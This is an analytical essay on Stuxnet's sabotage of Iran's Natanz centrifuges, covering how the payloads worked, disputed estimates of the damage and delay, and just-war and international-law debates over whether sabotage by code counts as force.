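# Stuxnet and the ethics of cyber sabotage as an alternative to military strikes

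## Natanz, Stuxnet and the argument for sabotage over bombing

Stuxnet is a computer worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. A Belarusian security company found the worm in June 2010, and two years later The New York Times reported that the United States and Israel had built it together. Neither government has officially admitted this. The usual estimate is that Stuxnet wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges, and it caused no known deaths. It also infected about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran.

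Cyber sabotage means covertly damaging or disrupting a target's equipment, data or work with computer code. Stuxnet is the main historical case for the claim that cyber sabotage is a less harmful way to stop a dangerous programme than a kinetic strike, an attack with bombs, missiles, drones or explosives. Both are forms of counterproliferation, the active measures states take to stop a state or group from getting a dangerous weapon or capability. The two methods can now be compared at Natanz itself, because Israel and the United States bombed the plant in June 2025 and the United States struck it again in March 2026.

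### Enrichment and the plant

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. About seven atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which is a little heavier and cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while a typical nuclear weapon needs about 90 per cent.

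A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by weight. Operators feed uranium hexafluoride gas at very low pressure into a thin cylinder called the rotor, which spins at very high speed. The spinning throws the heavier molecules outwards, so the gas near the axis ends up slightly richer in uranium-235 than the gas near the wall, and separate pipes draw off the two streams. Because one machine enriches the gas very little, engineers group centrifuges into stages and link the stages into a cascade, in which each stage sends its richer gas up to the next stage and its poorer gas back down. Industrial controllers, small computers that run machinery such as valves and motors, keep the process within its narrow limits, and Stuxnet did its damage through them.

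Until 2012 a cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, according to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) by Ralph Langner, a German specialist in the security of industrial control systems. The centrifuges were IR-1s, an obsolete model based on a European design that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. They broke down constantly, and Iran coped by building new ones faster than the old ones crashed.

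The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, because an operator can run enriched gas through the same kind of machine again to enrich it further. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, and loses none of the seven, it must remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 4 per cent, which leaves seven in 175. It must remove only about 167 more to reach roughly 90 per cent, which leaves seven in eight. Real plants lose some uranium-235, but they still remove most of the uranium-238 before reaching 4 per cent. In separative work, the industry's measure of enrichment effort, uranium at 4 per cent is about two thirds of the way to weapons grade, and uranium at 20 per cent about nine tenths. Inspectors can measure what went in and what came out, but the owner's intentions are a matter of judgement, and anyone who attacks a centrifuge hall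 is acting on that judgement.

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group in exile, publicly disclosed that Iran was building an enrichment site at Natanz. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, visited in February 2003 and reported 160 finished centrifuges and 1,000 more under construction. Under the inspection terms then in force, Iran did not have to declare the plant until six months before nuclear material arrived. Later that year inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at the site, which Iran said came from equipment contaminated in the country that supplied it. Iran suspended enrichment during talks with Britain, France and Germany and resumed it in January 2006. The UN Security Council called for a halt in four resolutions between 2006 and 2008. Iran continued, always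 maintaining that the programme was civilian, and by mid-2009 it had installed about 8,000 centrifuges in one of two underground halls.

### The operation as reported

The dates of the sabotage come partly from traces in the code and partly from what officials told journalists, and the two do not quite match.

*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, analyses the oldest version of the worm anyone has recovered. Its makers registered a control server on 3 November 2005, and somebody submitted a sample of the code to a public malware-scanning service on 15 November 2007. The registration proves only preparation, so the worm was in development by 2005 but is first known to have been in circulation in 2007. Later versions, compiled on 22 June 2009, 1 March 2010 and 14 April 2010, spread more aggressively and attacked the centrifuges in a different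 way. Symantec's researchers know of further versions that nobody has found.

The other line of evidence comes mostly from David Sanger of The New York Times, who interviewed American officials. Kamiński (2020) summarises his account in *Operation Olympics Games*. American agencies drew up the plan, code-named Olympic Games, in 2006 under President George W. Bush. The National Security Agency first collected data on how the plant worked, then developed the worm with Unit 8200, its Israeli counterpart. The partners tested it on a replica of Natanz that used centrifuges Libya had given up, and in 2008, at the end of Bush's term, Washington decided to use it. Anderson and Sadjadpour, in a timeline of cyber operations involving Iran, put the start in 2007. A decision in 2008 is hard to reconcile with a sample that was already public in November 2007. An early version may have gone out before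 the tests that Sanger's sources remembered, or the sources may have misremembered the dates.

Barack Obama ordered an increase in the attacks during his first months in office, as PRI's *Obama ordered cyberattacks on Iran, says New York Times* (2012) relates. In an interview on the radio programme Fresh Air, which GBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) records, Sanger described regular meetings at which officials told Obama what the latest version had done and he authorised the next step. The company VirusBlokAda identified the worm in June 2010. The Times published Sanger's account on 1 June 2012. (In the interview a few days later Sanger placed the worm's escape from Natanz at the end of 2010, which cannot be right, since security firms had been taking it apart since the summer.)

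The reported motive matters more to the moral argument than any of these dates. In the published accounts retold in Aanonsen's *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025), Bush saw two bad options: backing an Israeli air strike, or continuing diplomacy that might fail and would not reassure Israel. He asked for a third, and US Strategic Command offered a cyber operation. Israel had shown that it was willing to bomb a reactor when it struck one in Syria in 2007. According to press reports that Kamiński cites, early in 2008 it asked Washington for powerful bunker-busting bombs, refuelling equipment and the right to fly over Iraq on the way to Natanz. Washington refused and offered a share in the sabotage instead. Kamiński judges that the operation slowed Iran by only about a year, and that its real success was letting the United States avoid bombing and discouraging Israel from doing so.

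An American strike looks improbable by the time Stuxnet is supposed to have prevented one. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he treated force as a last resort, and he thought the November 2007 US intelligence estimate that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003 had tied his hands. If Stuxnet replaced a strike, it was more likely an Israeli one, without the American bombs that Israel had asked for. Even that rests on the recollections of participants, who had reason to describe their work as avoiding a war. Aanonsen makes a related criticism of the academic literature, that scholars who credit Stuxnet with calming the conflict rely on the assumption that military force was the realistic alternative.

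### Terms from just war theory

Just war theory is a tradition of thought about when force is right and how people may fight. Most of its adherents think force needs a just cause, typically defence against an attack that is under way or imminent. Several of its other terms often come up in arguments about sabotage.

- Discrimination is the requirement to direct attacks only at legitimate targets. A pilot who bombs a missile depot observes it, and one who bombs a market to frighten the town does not.
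- Proportionality is the requirement that expected harm not be excessive in relation to the good sought. Levelling an apartment block to destroy one crate of rifles would violate it.
- Last resort is the requirement that a state try less harmful means, or reasonably rule them out, before it uses force. A government that bombs a factory the day before the owner is due to open it to inspectors has not met it.
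- Collateral harm is harm to people or property that were not the target, such as the patients of a clinic that loses power when a bomb hits the barracks next door.
- Force short of war covers limited uses of force, such as a single raid or act of sabotage, that do not amount to war. Israel's 2007 raid on the Syrian reactor is an example.

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, whether technically, politically or by the attacker's admission. Investigators make a technical attribution when, for example, they trace the explosive that brought down a bridge to one army's stores. Attribution matters here because nobody can hold an unknown attacker to the other requirements.

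### The argument in steps

People usually argue for sabotage over bombing by remarking that sabotage leaves no smoking ruins. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Other states may rightly use force to stop the programme.
2. Sabotage can delay the programme about as much as a strike can.
3. Sabotage harms far fewer people than a strike does, and it stays on its target.
4. What sabotage costs in accountability and precedent does not outweigh that gain.

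Therefore sabotage is morally preferable to a strike.

This conclusion only ranks the two acts and leaves open whether a state may do either. A burglar who picks the lock while the family is away behaves better than one who breaks down the door while they are asleep inside, but both do wrong. To show that sabotage is permissible, the argument would also have to establish that the strike is justified in the actual circumstances, and that this justification extends to a less harmful act with the same aim and about the same effect. Premise 1, that force is acceptable in principle, supplies part of this. Without that premise, premises 2 to 4 could all be true and sabotage could still be the lesser of two wrongs.

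If premise 1 is true, on the other hand, the requirement of last resort means that a state that could get the same delay by sabotage would have no right to bomb at all, which is a stronger conclusion than the argument's defenders usually notice. But if sabotage is a use of force, the requirement applies to it too, and the state must try negotiation and sanctions first. The argument compares sabotage only with bombing, so one can accept every premise and still think that a negotiated limit, of the kind Iran accepted in 2015, would have been better than both.

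Premise 2, on delay, and premise 3, on harm, are also in tension, because both must hold for the same operation. Very cautious code may hurt nobody but also achieve nothing. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work Aanonsen discusses, argues that operations of this kind trade speed, intensity and control against one another, so improving one tends to weaken the others. If Maschmeyer is right, an attacker who wants as much delay as a bomb would cause may have to give up some of the control that made sabotage attractive. Jason Healey, another scholar of cyber conflict, replies that this underrates what repeated operations can achieve together. Stuxnet took years to prepare and had several versions, which fits either view.

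### Early defenders and doubters

The fullest early defence came from James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in *In Defense of Stuxnet* (2012). Lewis argued that every alternative, from sabotage teams and air strikes to missiles and even occupation, carried more risk of losses, turmoil and escalation. Stuxnet's makers had written it carefully to avoid collateral damage, and it produced no pictures of weeping civilians and no captured pilot. Lewis held that Iran's violations of its nuclear commitments and its threats against Israel justified active measures, and called covert action "a middle ground between acquiescence and open war". Lewis also denied that Stuxnet had set a harmful precedent, arguing that states able to mount such an attack on the United States had held back because they feared a violent response, and that Stuxnet had not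 changed that calculation.

Lewis lists no peaceful alternatives to sabotage, so the list supports preferring sabotage to a strike but does little to show that sabotage is permissible. That argument has to rest on what Lewis says about Iran's conduct. The essay also gives no estimate of the delay. Lewis remarks that the code cost much less than one F-16 fighter, but this comparison seems to count only the code. Kamiński also counts the laboratories, spies and intelligence work, and concludes that the operation cost a great deal.

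In *Acts of War in the Computer Age*, published in The National Interest, the former CIA analyst Paul Pillar was of two minds about Stuxnet. He was responding to a report that the Pentagon was leaning towards a test of "equivalence", under which computer sabotage counts as an act of war if it causes death, damage or disruption comparable to a conventional attack. Pillar thought Stuxnet was a good idea insofar as it replaced an attack on Iran or delayed one substantially, because such an attack would have been disastrous for the United States. But he also thought that, under the equivalence test, Stuxnet was a wrongful act of war, because Iran had a right to its nuclear programme and had not committed an act of war that would justify the sabotage. Under the same test, he added, Iran would have had the right to respond with military force. Pillar thus accepted something close to the comparative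 conclusion and, if the test is sound, rejected premise 1.

In December 2010, when few people had studied the code as closely, Langner told The Jerusalem Post that Stuxnet had set Iran back two years. Katz reported the interview in *Stuxnet virus set back Iran's nuclear program by 2 years*, which quotes Langner calling the attack "nearly as effective as a military strike, but even better", because it had caused no deaths and no full-blown war. That claim combines premises 2 and 3. Three years later Langner was far less sure about the delay, because nobody knew how many controllers the worm had infected, and the trouble visible in the IAEA's 2009 reports could in theory have had another cause. Langner had also come to think that others would copy the attack. The code fitted one plant, but the tactics were generic, and about 30 nations already had offensive cyber programmes. Lewis and Langner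 disagree on the factual question of whether Stuxnet taught other attackers anything they could use, and premise 4 depends heavily on the answer.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) extended the argument to rival states' AI projects. They proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any such project. They liken covert sabotage of a rival's AI training to Stuxnet and place it on an escalation ladder below open cyberattacks, with kinetic strikes on data centres higher still. They think those strikes will probably be unnecessary.

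## What Stuxnet did to the centrifuges

Premise 2 is that sabotage can delay a programme about as much as a strike can. Stuxnet is the best-documented test of this, but experts still disagree about the result. They can work out from the code what the attackers tried to do. To find out what happened in the halls at Natanz, they rely on the IAEA's quarterly counts of machines and uranium, what diplomats told reporters, and a few statements by Iranian officials.

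### The two payloads

A payload is the part of a malicious program that does the intended damage. Langner analysed Stuxnet's two payloads, which were designed to break centrifuge rotors in different ways.

The earlier payload, in the version someone submitted for scanning in 2007, attacked the centrifuges' protection system. Iran had built this system because its IR-1 centrifuges failed so often. It cut a failing centrifuge off from its neighbours so that engineers could replace it while the rest kept running. Langner thinks Iran could not have sustained enrichment without it. The payload took over the controllers that ran the system and raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, which normally run at close to a vacuum. Extra gas strains the rotor, and if the pressure rises far enough, the gas turns solid and can wreck the machine.

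At the start of an attack, the payload recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop until the attack was over. The operators' screens showed normal operation, and any alarm software received the same false readings. The plant's own control program kept running but no longer affected the equipment.

The later payload, which the attackers introduced in 2009, was much simpler and changed the speed of the rotors. An IR-1 normally spins at 63,000 revolutions per minute. The payload raised that to 84,600 for fifteen minutes and then let the machines return to normal. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop, at 120 revolutions per minute, and brought them back up, which took fifty minutes in all. Langner doubts that the burst of speed alone destroyed many centrifuges. Slowing them was also dangerous because a rotor vibrates at certain critical speeds, which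 are below the IR-1's normal speed. The rotor passes through them on the way down and again on the way up, and the vibration may break it.

Many accounts merge the two attacks. Warrick's February 2011 Washington Post story, *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*, described operators receiving false signals while their centrifuges spun too fast. Langner says this is the most common technical mistake about Stuxnet, because only the pressure attack replayed recorded readings. During the speed attack, the payload suspended the plant's control program, so any display of rotor speed would have stayed at its last value, which looked right because rotor speed is constant in normal operation. This deception was cruder, and Langner thinks staff could have heard 164 machines slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protectors.

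### A low-yield weapon

Langner calls Stuxnet a low-yield weapon because its makers chose to do less damage than they could have. The pressure payload could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once for every controller it infected by letting the gas turn solid, but it monitored the machines and stopped before that happened. The speed payload left the protection system working, although Stuxnet's makers already had code that could disable that system. Langner infers that they wanted to shorten the life of the rotors, so that machines would fail early and apparently by chance. Iranian engineers would have traced a mass failure to its cause fairly easily.

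Langner also thinks a mass failure would have gained the attackers little. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 ready to bring into service. He estimates that destroying every running machine would have set Iran back no more than the two years he credits to Stuxnet. In 1981 an earthquake destroyed 4,000 centrifuges in Pakistan, but the country still acquired nuclear weapons.

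Slow attrition had the further advantage of confusing the engineers, who would blame their own workmanship or conclude that they did not understand their control systems. A count of broken machines would not include that harm. Langner's evidence for it is that Pakistan went from nothing to successful production of low-enriched uranium in two years, while Iran took more than ten. But most of those years had passed before Stuxnet was released, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the worm added.

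Other analysts think the attackers wanted more destruction than the first payload caused. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated in *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) that the pressure attack could have destroyed about 30 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade, or 18 per cent, if those in the stage where gas enters survived. Early failures at Natanz did reach 20 per cent, although incompetent operation could also explain that. The institute also found two periods, most of 2007 and the months around the start of 2009, when the plant needed more gas than it should have for the enriched uranium it made. It called its conclusion preliminary.

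Langner offers other possible reasons for the switch. The pressure attack may have achieved nothing or destroyed machines only by accident, or somebody may have wanted to try something new. If Langner is right about the low yield, the attackers intended the modest damage, while the institute's reading is that they had hoped for more.

### Counting the broken machines

The usual figure of 1,000 wrecked centrifuges comes partly from IAEA camera footage. Under its agreement with Iran, the agency filmed everything that passed through the doors at Natanz, and inspectors later examined each item. Warrick reported that the cameras recorded workers hauling out crate after crate of broken equipment between late 2009 and the spring of 2010. Diplomats from two European governments who had seen the agency's records estimated that workers had removed between 900 and 1,000 machines. The inspectors could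 not tell why the machines had failed. Iranian officials told them that the centrifuges had stood idle for months and needed refurbishing.

In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), Albright, Brannan and Walrond concluded from the IAEA's published reports that about 1,000 centrifuges had broken, roughly six cascades' worth. Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009. In one block of 18 cascades, the number enriching uranium fell from 12 in June 2009 to six in November, and by February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18.

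The evidence that Stuxnet caused the centrifuge failures is circumstantial but good. The normal speed written into the code almost exactly matches the IR-1's, and the top speed is close to the most its aluminium rotor can stand. The timing also fits. The version with the speed attack dates from June 2009, and in November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said that a virus had been sent to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago". Salehi added that Iran had stopped it before it did any harm, but six days later a news agency quoted President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitting problems with a limited number of centrifuges. However, Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the drive equipment that the code looked for. A badly made batch of centrifuges could also have caused the failures, though that would not easily explain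 why they ran for so long first.

Stuxnet may have broken closer to 500 centrifuges than the 1,000 that popular accounts usually attribute to it, if the diplomats' count included ordinary failures. Officials close to the IAEA told the institute that IR-1s could fail at a rate of ten per cent a year even in normal conditions, which is about 430 of the 8,692 installed machines in six months. The count could also have missed some damage, because the cameras recorded only what left the building. In January 2011 the institute estimated that about 2,000 IR-1s had broken since 2007. USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* gives the same figure but warns that Stuxnet was only one possible cause.

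At the end of 2010, Langner's company expected the true loss to be far higher than the institute's figure and thought the next IAEA inspection would settle the question. It did not, and in 2013 Langner still called the outcome at the plant unclear.

### Output during the attack

Production of enriched uranium at Natanz did not fall. According to Albright and colleagues, output of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while Iran was removing the broken machines, and then held steady for many months. Judging by the IAEA's figures, the 11 cascades that Iran disconnected seem to have come from the 12 that had already stopped enriching by November, so losing them reduced production little. Iran's managers were also working hard to hide the damage. One diplomat told Warrick that they "were determined that the IAEA's reports would not show any drop in production".

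The plant still showed signs of strain. It was using more gas for each kilogram of product, and six cascades in the damaged block remained out of service in August 2010. In November Iran halted all enrichment without giving a reason. In *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War*, Farwell and Rohozinski (2011) write that the stoppage lasted a week and that the number of operating centrifuges fell by 23 per cent between mid-2009 and mid-2010, perhaps because of the worm.

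In January 2011 the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, published a study by Ivanka Barzashka that found no slowdown. According to Eurasia Review's summary, *Report Shows Iran Improved Uranium Enrichment In 2010*, Barzashka calculated from IAEA data that enrichment capacity at Natanz had grown during 2010 and that the centrifuges were performing about 60 per cent better than the year before. That would shorten the time Iran needed to make a bomb. The same month, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said that the programme had slowed and credited sanctions. Jones, in *Facing the Reality of Iran as a De Facto Nuclear State*, used the IAEA's February 2012 report to show that production at Natanz had doubled since 2009.

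### How long the delay was

Rising output does not by itself show that Stuxnet failed. Measuring any delay requires comparing actual output with what Natanz would have produced without the attack, which nobody can observe. Suppose, using invented figures, that Natanz would otherwise have made 150 kilograms a month but made 120 a month for ten months because of the attack. The stock would have risen every month, yet Iran would have ended up 300 kilograms short, which is two and a half months' work at the slower rate. Barzashka accepted that growth might have been faster without the worm. The IAEA's data show that Iran did not lose ground, but not how much more it would have gained without the attack.

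Estimates of the delay Stuxnet caused differ widely. American officials claimed a setback of eighteen months to two years, according to the Inquiries Journal article *Stuxnet*. In 2013, Langner still estimated two years, but his paper showed no calculation and called the outcome unclear. Kamiński estimated about a year.

Albright's institute took a middle position in a February 2011 update. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the institute called the effect "significant" because the attack had delayed the plant's expansion and used up part of a limited supply of replacement centrifuges. But the institute also said that the attack had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. The Iran Times, in its account of the update, mentioned a possible ceiling of 12,000 to 15,000 on the number of IR-1s that Iran could ever build. If so, Langner's 5,000 spares gave Iran less protection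 than they seemed to, because each wrecked machine brought it closer to running out.

Stuxnet seems to have had little lasting effect on Iran's enrichment programme. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Stricker and Dubowitz's *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress* describes a programme that kept expanding until the strikes of June 2025.

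In 2013 the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that Stuxnet supports almost the reverse of a popular theory, that the internet gives weak states cheap ways to hurt strong ones. Turning code into a weapon that reliably breaks machinery is complicated and uncertain work, he argued, and it slightly increases the advantage that strong states already have. In a passage that the Cato Institute quotes, he wrote that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". According to Langner, the makers must have tested the payloads on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas, since both attacks have quite different effects on empty machines. So most states that could carry out such an attack could also bomb the target, and they have a real choice between the two.

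Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) went further than Lindsay, judging the evidence of the worm's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed. It suggests that, in hindsight, the attack may even have benefited Iran. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* explains that Iran became more careful about protecting its plants, which made another such attack harder, while the rest of the world believed the programme had suffered a major setback and left it to "progress quietly".

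The claim that Stuxnet did not set back Iran's output is better supported than the claim that Iran gained overall, because it comes directly from the inspectors' inventories. Whether Iran gained overall depends on how it and other governments would have behaved without the attack, which the inventories can't show. Barzashka also wrote the 2011 study, using the same kind of data, so the two publications are not independent evidence.

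Stuxnet most likely slowed the plant's expansion during 2010 and delayed Iran by some months, perhaps as much as a year, without reducing its stock of uranium. A two-year delay is possible, but nobody has published calculations to support it.

### What a delay of months is worth

The value of a delay depends on what happens during it, and Barzashka's complaint was about timing. The Daily Dot quotes the article's conclusion that Iran was not about to make a weapon, and that a delay would have been valuable only if it had been. The 2007 US intelligence estimate that Iran had stopped its weapons work also suggests that it was not about to make one.

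A defender of the operation can reply that nobody could be sure of Iran's intentions, and that every working centrifuge would shorten the time Iran needed to build a bomb if it ever chose to. That is reasonable, but it makes the operation a kind of insurance. The benefit is some months of extra warning, which are worth less the more likely it is that Iran would not have tried to build a bomb in that period.

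Stuxnet may have given diplomacy more time, but the few months Iran lost in 2010 can hardly have been the deciding factor when it agreed to freeze parts of its nuclear programme temporarily. That agreement came in November 2013, more than three years after the damage. Barzashka thought the attack had made a diplomatic solution harder to reach.

Proportionality is harder to satisfy when the benefit is small, even if the sabotage kills nobody. Stuxnet infected as many outside computers, and other attackers could learn as much from it, whether it set Iran back two years or two months. According to Warrick, Albright doubted that the limited success justified a tactic that would probably provoke retaliation.

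The requirement concerns the harm and good that planners expect when they decide, and Stuxnet's planners may have had grounds in 2009 to hope for more than they got. Anyone who proposes a similar operation today can look at the results from Natanz, and has to explain either why another attempt would do better or why a delay of a few months would be enough.

A short delay also weakens the argument from last resort, which rules out bombing only where sabotage would achieve as much. If bombing would gain years, and the government believes it needs years, it can say that it tried the gentler method without success, and the sabotage becomes a step toward the strike it was meant to replace. If bombing would also gain only months, sabotage is the better choice, but the case for using either kind of force is much weaker.

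A government could try to add up months of delay by repeating the attack, which is close to what Healey has in mind. This was a problem at Natanz because, as Barzashka described, Iran became more cautious once it knew about the sabotage. A campaign that has to continue for years to have any effect is also hard to describe as a single limited act, so its defenders need to justify years of hidden attacks on another country's industry.

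The operation might have been worthwhile even if it hardly slowed the plant. If Bush's aim was to hold back an Israeli raid, Israel's leaders only had to believe that the programme was in trouble. In December 2010 an Israeli newspaper published Katz's interview with Langner, in which they discussed a two-year setback. But according to Barzashka, the same belief let Iran carry on undisturbed. This defence credits Stuxnet with a peace that depended on people overestimating the damage, and every three months the IAEA was publishing figures that could correct them.

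## Whether sabotage by computer is a use of force that needs a just cause

Some defenders of sabotage would like to argue without Premise 1, which is that other states may rightly use force to stop the programme. A government can spy on a centrifuge plant or refuse to sell it parts without the kind of cause that would justify a war. If sabotage by code is morally like spying or an embargo, Stuxnet's defenders have much less to prove, but if it is like bombing, they need a just cause for it.

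### War, violence and broken machines

The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in 2011 that cyber attacks are not war. By his definition, an act of war must be lethal, political and instrumental, that is, a means to some end (summarised in Denning and Strawser, 2014, *Moral Cyber Weapons*). Rid found that cyber attacks alone do not meet all three conditions, and classed them as sabotage, espionage or subversion. Stuxnet was political and instrumental but killed nobody, so for Rid it was sabotage.

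Premise 1 is about force, though, which is a broader category than war. A commando who blows up the lathes in an empty factory has used force even if nobody is hurt and no war follows. James Lewis, who defended Stuxnet, accepted that sabotage can involve force without being an act of war. Finlay, in *Just war, cyber war, and the concept of violence*, also moves the question away from war and asks whether some cyber threats are a form of violence.

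Another doubt is that if the law prohibits only physical force, and software is not physical, then the prohibition does not cover cyber weapons. The philosopher Ryan Jenkins replied that every copy of Stuxnet was in a particular place, such as a memory stick or a controller, and made things happen there, which is very strong evidence that it was physical. He also thought the question made no moral difference, because the effects were undeniably physical. This second answer is enough, because somebody who sends a forged telegram ordering a dam keeper to open the gates has flooded the valley, whether or not the message is physical.

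In *The Ethics of Cyberwarfare*, the philosopher Randall Dipert (2010) argued that just war theory fits cyber attacks badly. The theory's standard just cause is aggression, and its standard example of aggression is armed soldiers crossing a border. Dipert pointed out that a cyber attack sends no soldiers or missiles into a country, and compared it to jamming the country's radio from outside or blockading its ports. Because cyber attacks can badly damage a nation's vital interests without killing anyone or destroying anything, he wanted moral theory to count harm to the working of information systems as well as death and physical destruction.

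Colonel James Cook of the US Air Force Academy objected in *'Cyberation' and Just War Doctrine* (2010) that Dipert had made just war theory seem not to apply by defining cyber warfare as mostly harmless. Most just war principles concern effects, whatever the means. They give the best guidance when people know or can strongly predict the effects, can link them to somebody who intended them, and can see that they amount to actual or imminent destruction. Cook compared cyberspace to the air, where most flying is civilian, yet nobody concludes that just war theory doesn't apply to air raids. Christopher Eberle, a philosopher at the US Naval Academy, also defended the tradition against Dipert.

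The disagreement between Cook and Dipert matters most for attacks that do no physical damage, such as one that scrambles a country's bank records. Stuxnet wrecked at least several hundred machines, so it is an easy case for Cook, and Dipert's doubts about non-destructive attacks barely apply to it.

Mariarosaria Taddeo proposed a more radical revision, based on Luciano Floridi's information ethics. Floridi treats everything that exists, including people, animals, files and machines, as an informational object with at least a minimal claim to exist and flourish. Together these objects make up what he calls the infosphere. In Taddeo's theory, an entity that damages the infosphere forfeits its claim. A state may wage information warfare only against such entities, and only to protect the infosphere, not to improve it. So breaking a centrifuge needs a justification even if it harms no human being.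 The theory also seems to rule out most attacks on a plant that has not yet done any damage.

Matt Sleat, a political theorist, objected that information ethics misidentifies what is wrong with an attack on computers. Sleat argued that such an attack is serious because it harms the people who depend on the computers, and that a theory that gives files moral standing of their own cannot explain when the attack would justify war. Sleat preferred to keep just war theory and broaden what it counts as harm to human beings. For Natanz, this view is more plausible than information ethics. Few people would care about the loss of an IR-1 centrifuge for its own sake, but Iranians lost property and some control over their own industry.

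### What the law counts as force

Fidler (2013) explains in *Was Stuxnet an Act of War?* that international lawyers avoid the phrase "act of war" and ask instead whether a state has committed an unlawful intervention, a use of force, an armed attack or an act of aggression. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes. Article 51 allows a state to defend itself if an armed attack occurs. The attacker therefore breaks the law if it uses force, but the victim may respond with force only if it has suffered an armed attack.

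*Use of force*, a reference page by NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), defines "force" in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter as armed force and operations of comparable scale and effects. The states that drafted the Charter in 1945 rejected a proposal to include economic coercion. Sanctions that ruin a currency are therefore not force, even if they hurt far more people than a worm that breaks centrifuges.

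The Tallinn Manual (2013), written by 20 researchers at the Tallinn centre's invitation, gives their view of how existing law applies to cyber operations. They held that acts that injure or kill people, or damage or destroy objects, are clearly uses of force. Michael Schmitt, the lead author, told The Washington Times (2013) that the researchers unanimously considered Stuxnet an act of force. They disagreed about whether its effects were severe enough to make it an armed attack.

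For doubtful cases the researchers listed eight factors that governments are likely to weigh:

- how severe the effects are
- how soon they appear
- how directly the operation causes them
- how deeply it intrudes
- how easily anyone can measure the effects
- whether the operation has a military character
- how closely a state is involved
- whether the law generally permits that kind of act

On several of these, Stuxnet looks less like force than a bomb does. The damage built up over months and was so hard to measure that Iran's engineers could not tell it from bad workmanship. But physical damage above a trivial level is enough by itself to count as force, so Stuxnet was still force, even though the low yield that Langner describes made it harder to notice.

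The disagreement about armed attack is harder to explain. In one passage the researchers agreed that any use of force that damages or destroys property is grave enough to be an armed attack. Elsewhere they said the harm must be significant. The loss of about 1,000 obsolete centrifuges, out of nearly 9,000, may or may not meet that standard. Those who thought Stuxnet was an armed attack did not rule out that it could be justified as anticipatory self-defence, meaning defence against an attack that has not yet begun.

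In Arms Control Law's *Stuxnet an “Act of Force” Against Iran* (2013), the law professor Dan Joyner argued that Stuxnet was an illegal use of force but not an armed attack. Joyner concluded that Iran could not lawfully reply with force but could take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps an injured state may take to make the wrongdoer stop. Joyner thought closing the Strait of Hormuz would have been disproportionate. Seizing some American or Israeli merchant ships as reparations might have been lawful, but Joyner thought it would be very imprudent and could lead to war.

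James Lewis disagreed with the manual and told the newspaper that cyberattacks would generally not be acts of force. Lewis's example was Estonia, where a wave of attacks in 2007 disabled government, media and bank networks but did not lead NATO to invoke its collective defence clause. Those attacks destroyed no machinery, so they are a poor comparison for Stuxnet. Lewis's criticism that the researchers were "writing way ahead of practice" is stronger, because states, not scholars, make international law.

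*Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the 2017 edition, kept the rules on force, with the warning that they are only the experts' opinion. Some governments have since adopted similar tests. Under Australia's 2020 position, reproduced on the CCDCOE page, the test is whether an operation could reasonably be expected to cause serious or extensive damage, including to a state's objects and infrastructure.

The manual's experts agreed that related small attacks by one state can together legally count as an armed attack. A government that repeatedly sabotages the same plant to accumulate months of delay therefore strengthens the other side's claim to reply with force.

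### Pillar's dilemma

The Pentagon's equivalence test classes sabotage by the damage it does. Pillar had mixed feelings about Stuxnet because he considered what follows if that test is right. The argument becomes a dilemma when one also considers what follows if the test is wrong.

If the test is right, anyone who wrecks centrifuges with code needs the same kind of just cause as someone who bombs them. Having fewer victims makes the attack easier to call proportionate, but it does not supply a just cause. Pillar thought Stuxnet lacked a just cause.

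The test may be wrong because bombs are a different kind of thing from code. Pillar gave some reasons to think so in The National Interest. Guns and bombs make people suffer directly, and societies have always reacted to them differently. If harmful effects are enough, a blockade or an economic embargo could be an act of war too, and Pillar asked whether anyone really believes that the 1941 oil embargo justified Japan's response. But if wrecking 1,000 Iranian centrifuges with code is not war, then Iran could wreck 1,000 American turbines the same way and the United States would have no right to answer with missiles. Pentagon officials were threatening such a response in 2011, and The Nation's *Cyberwar* accused them of hypocrisy.

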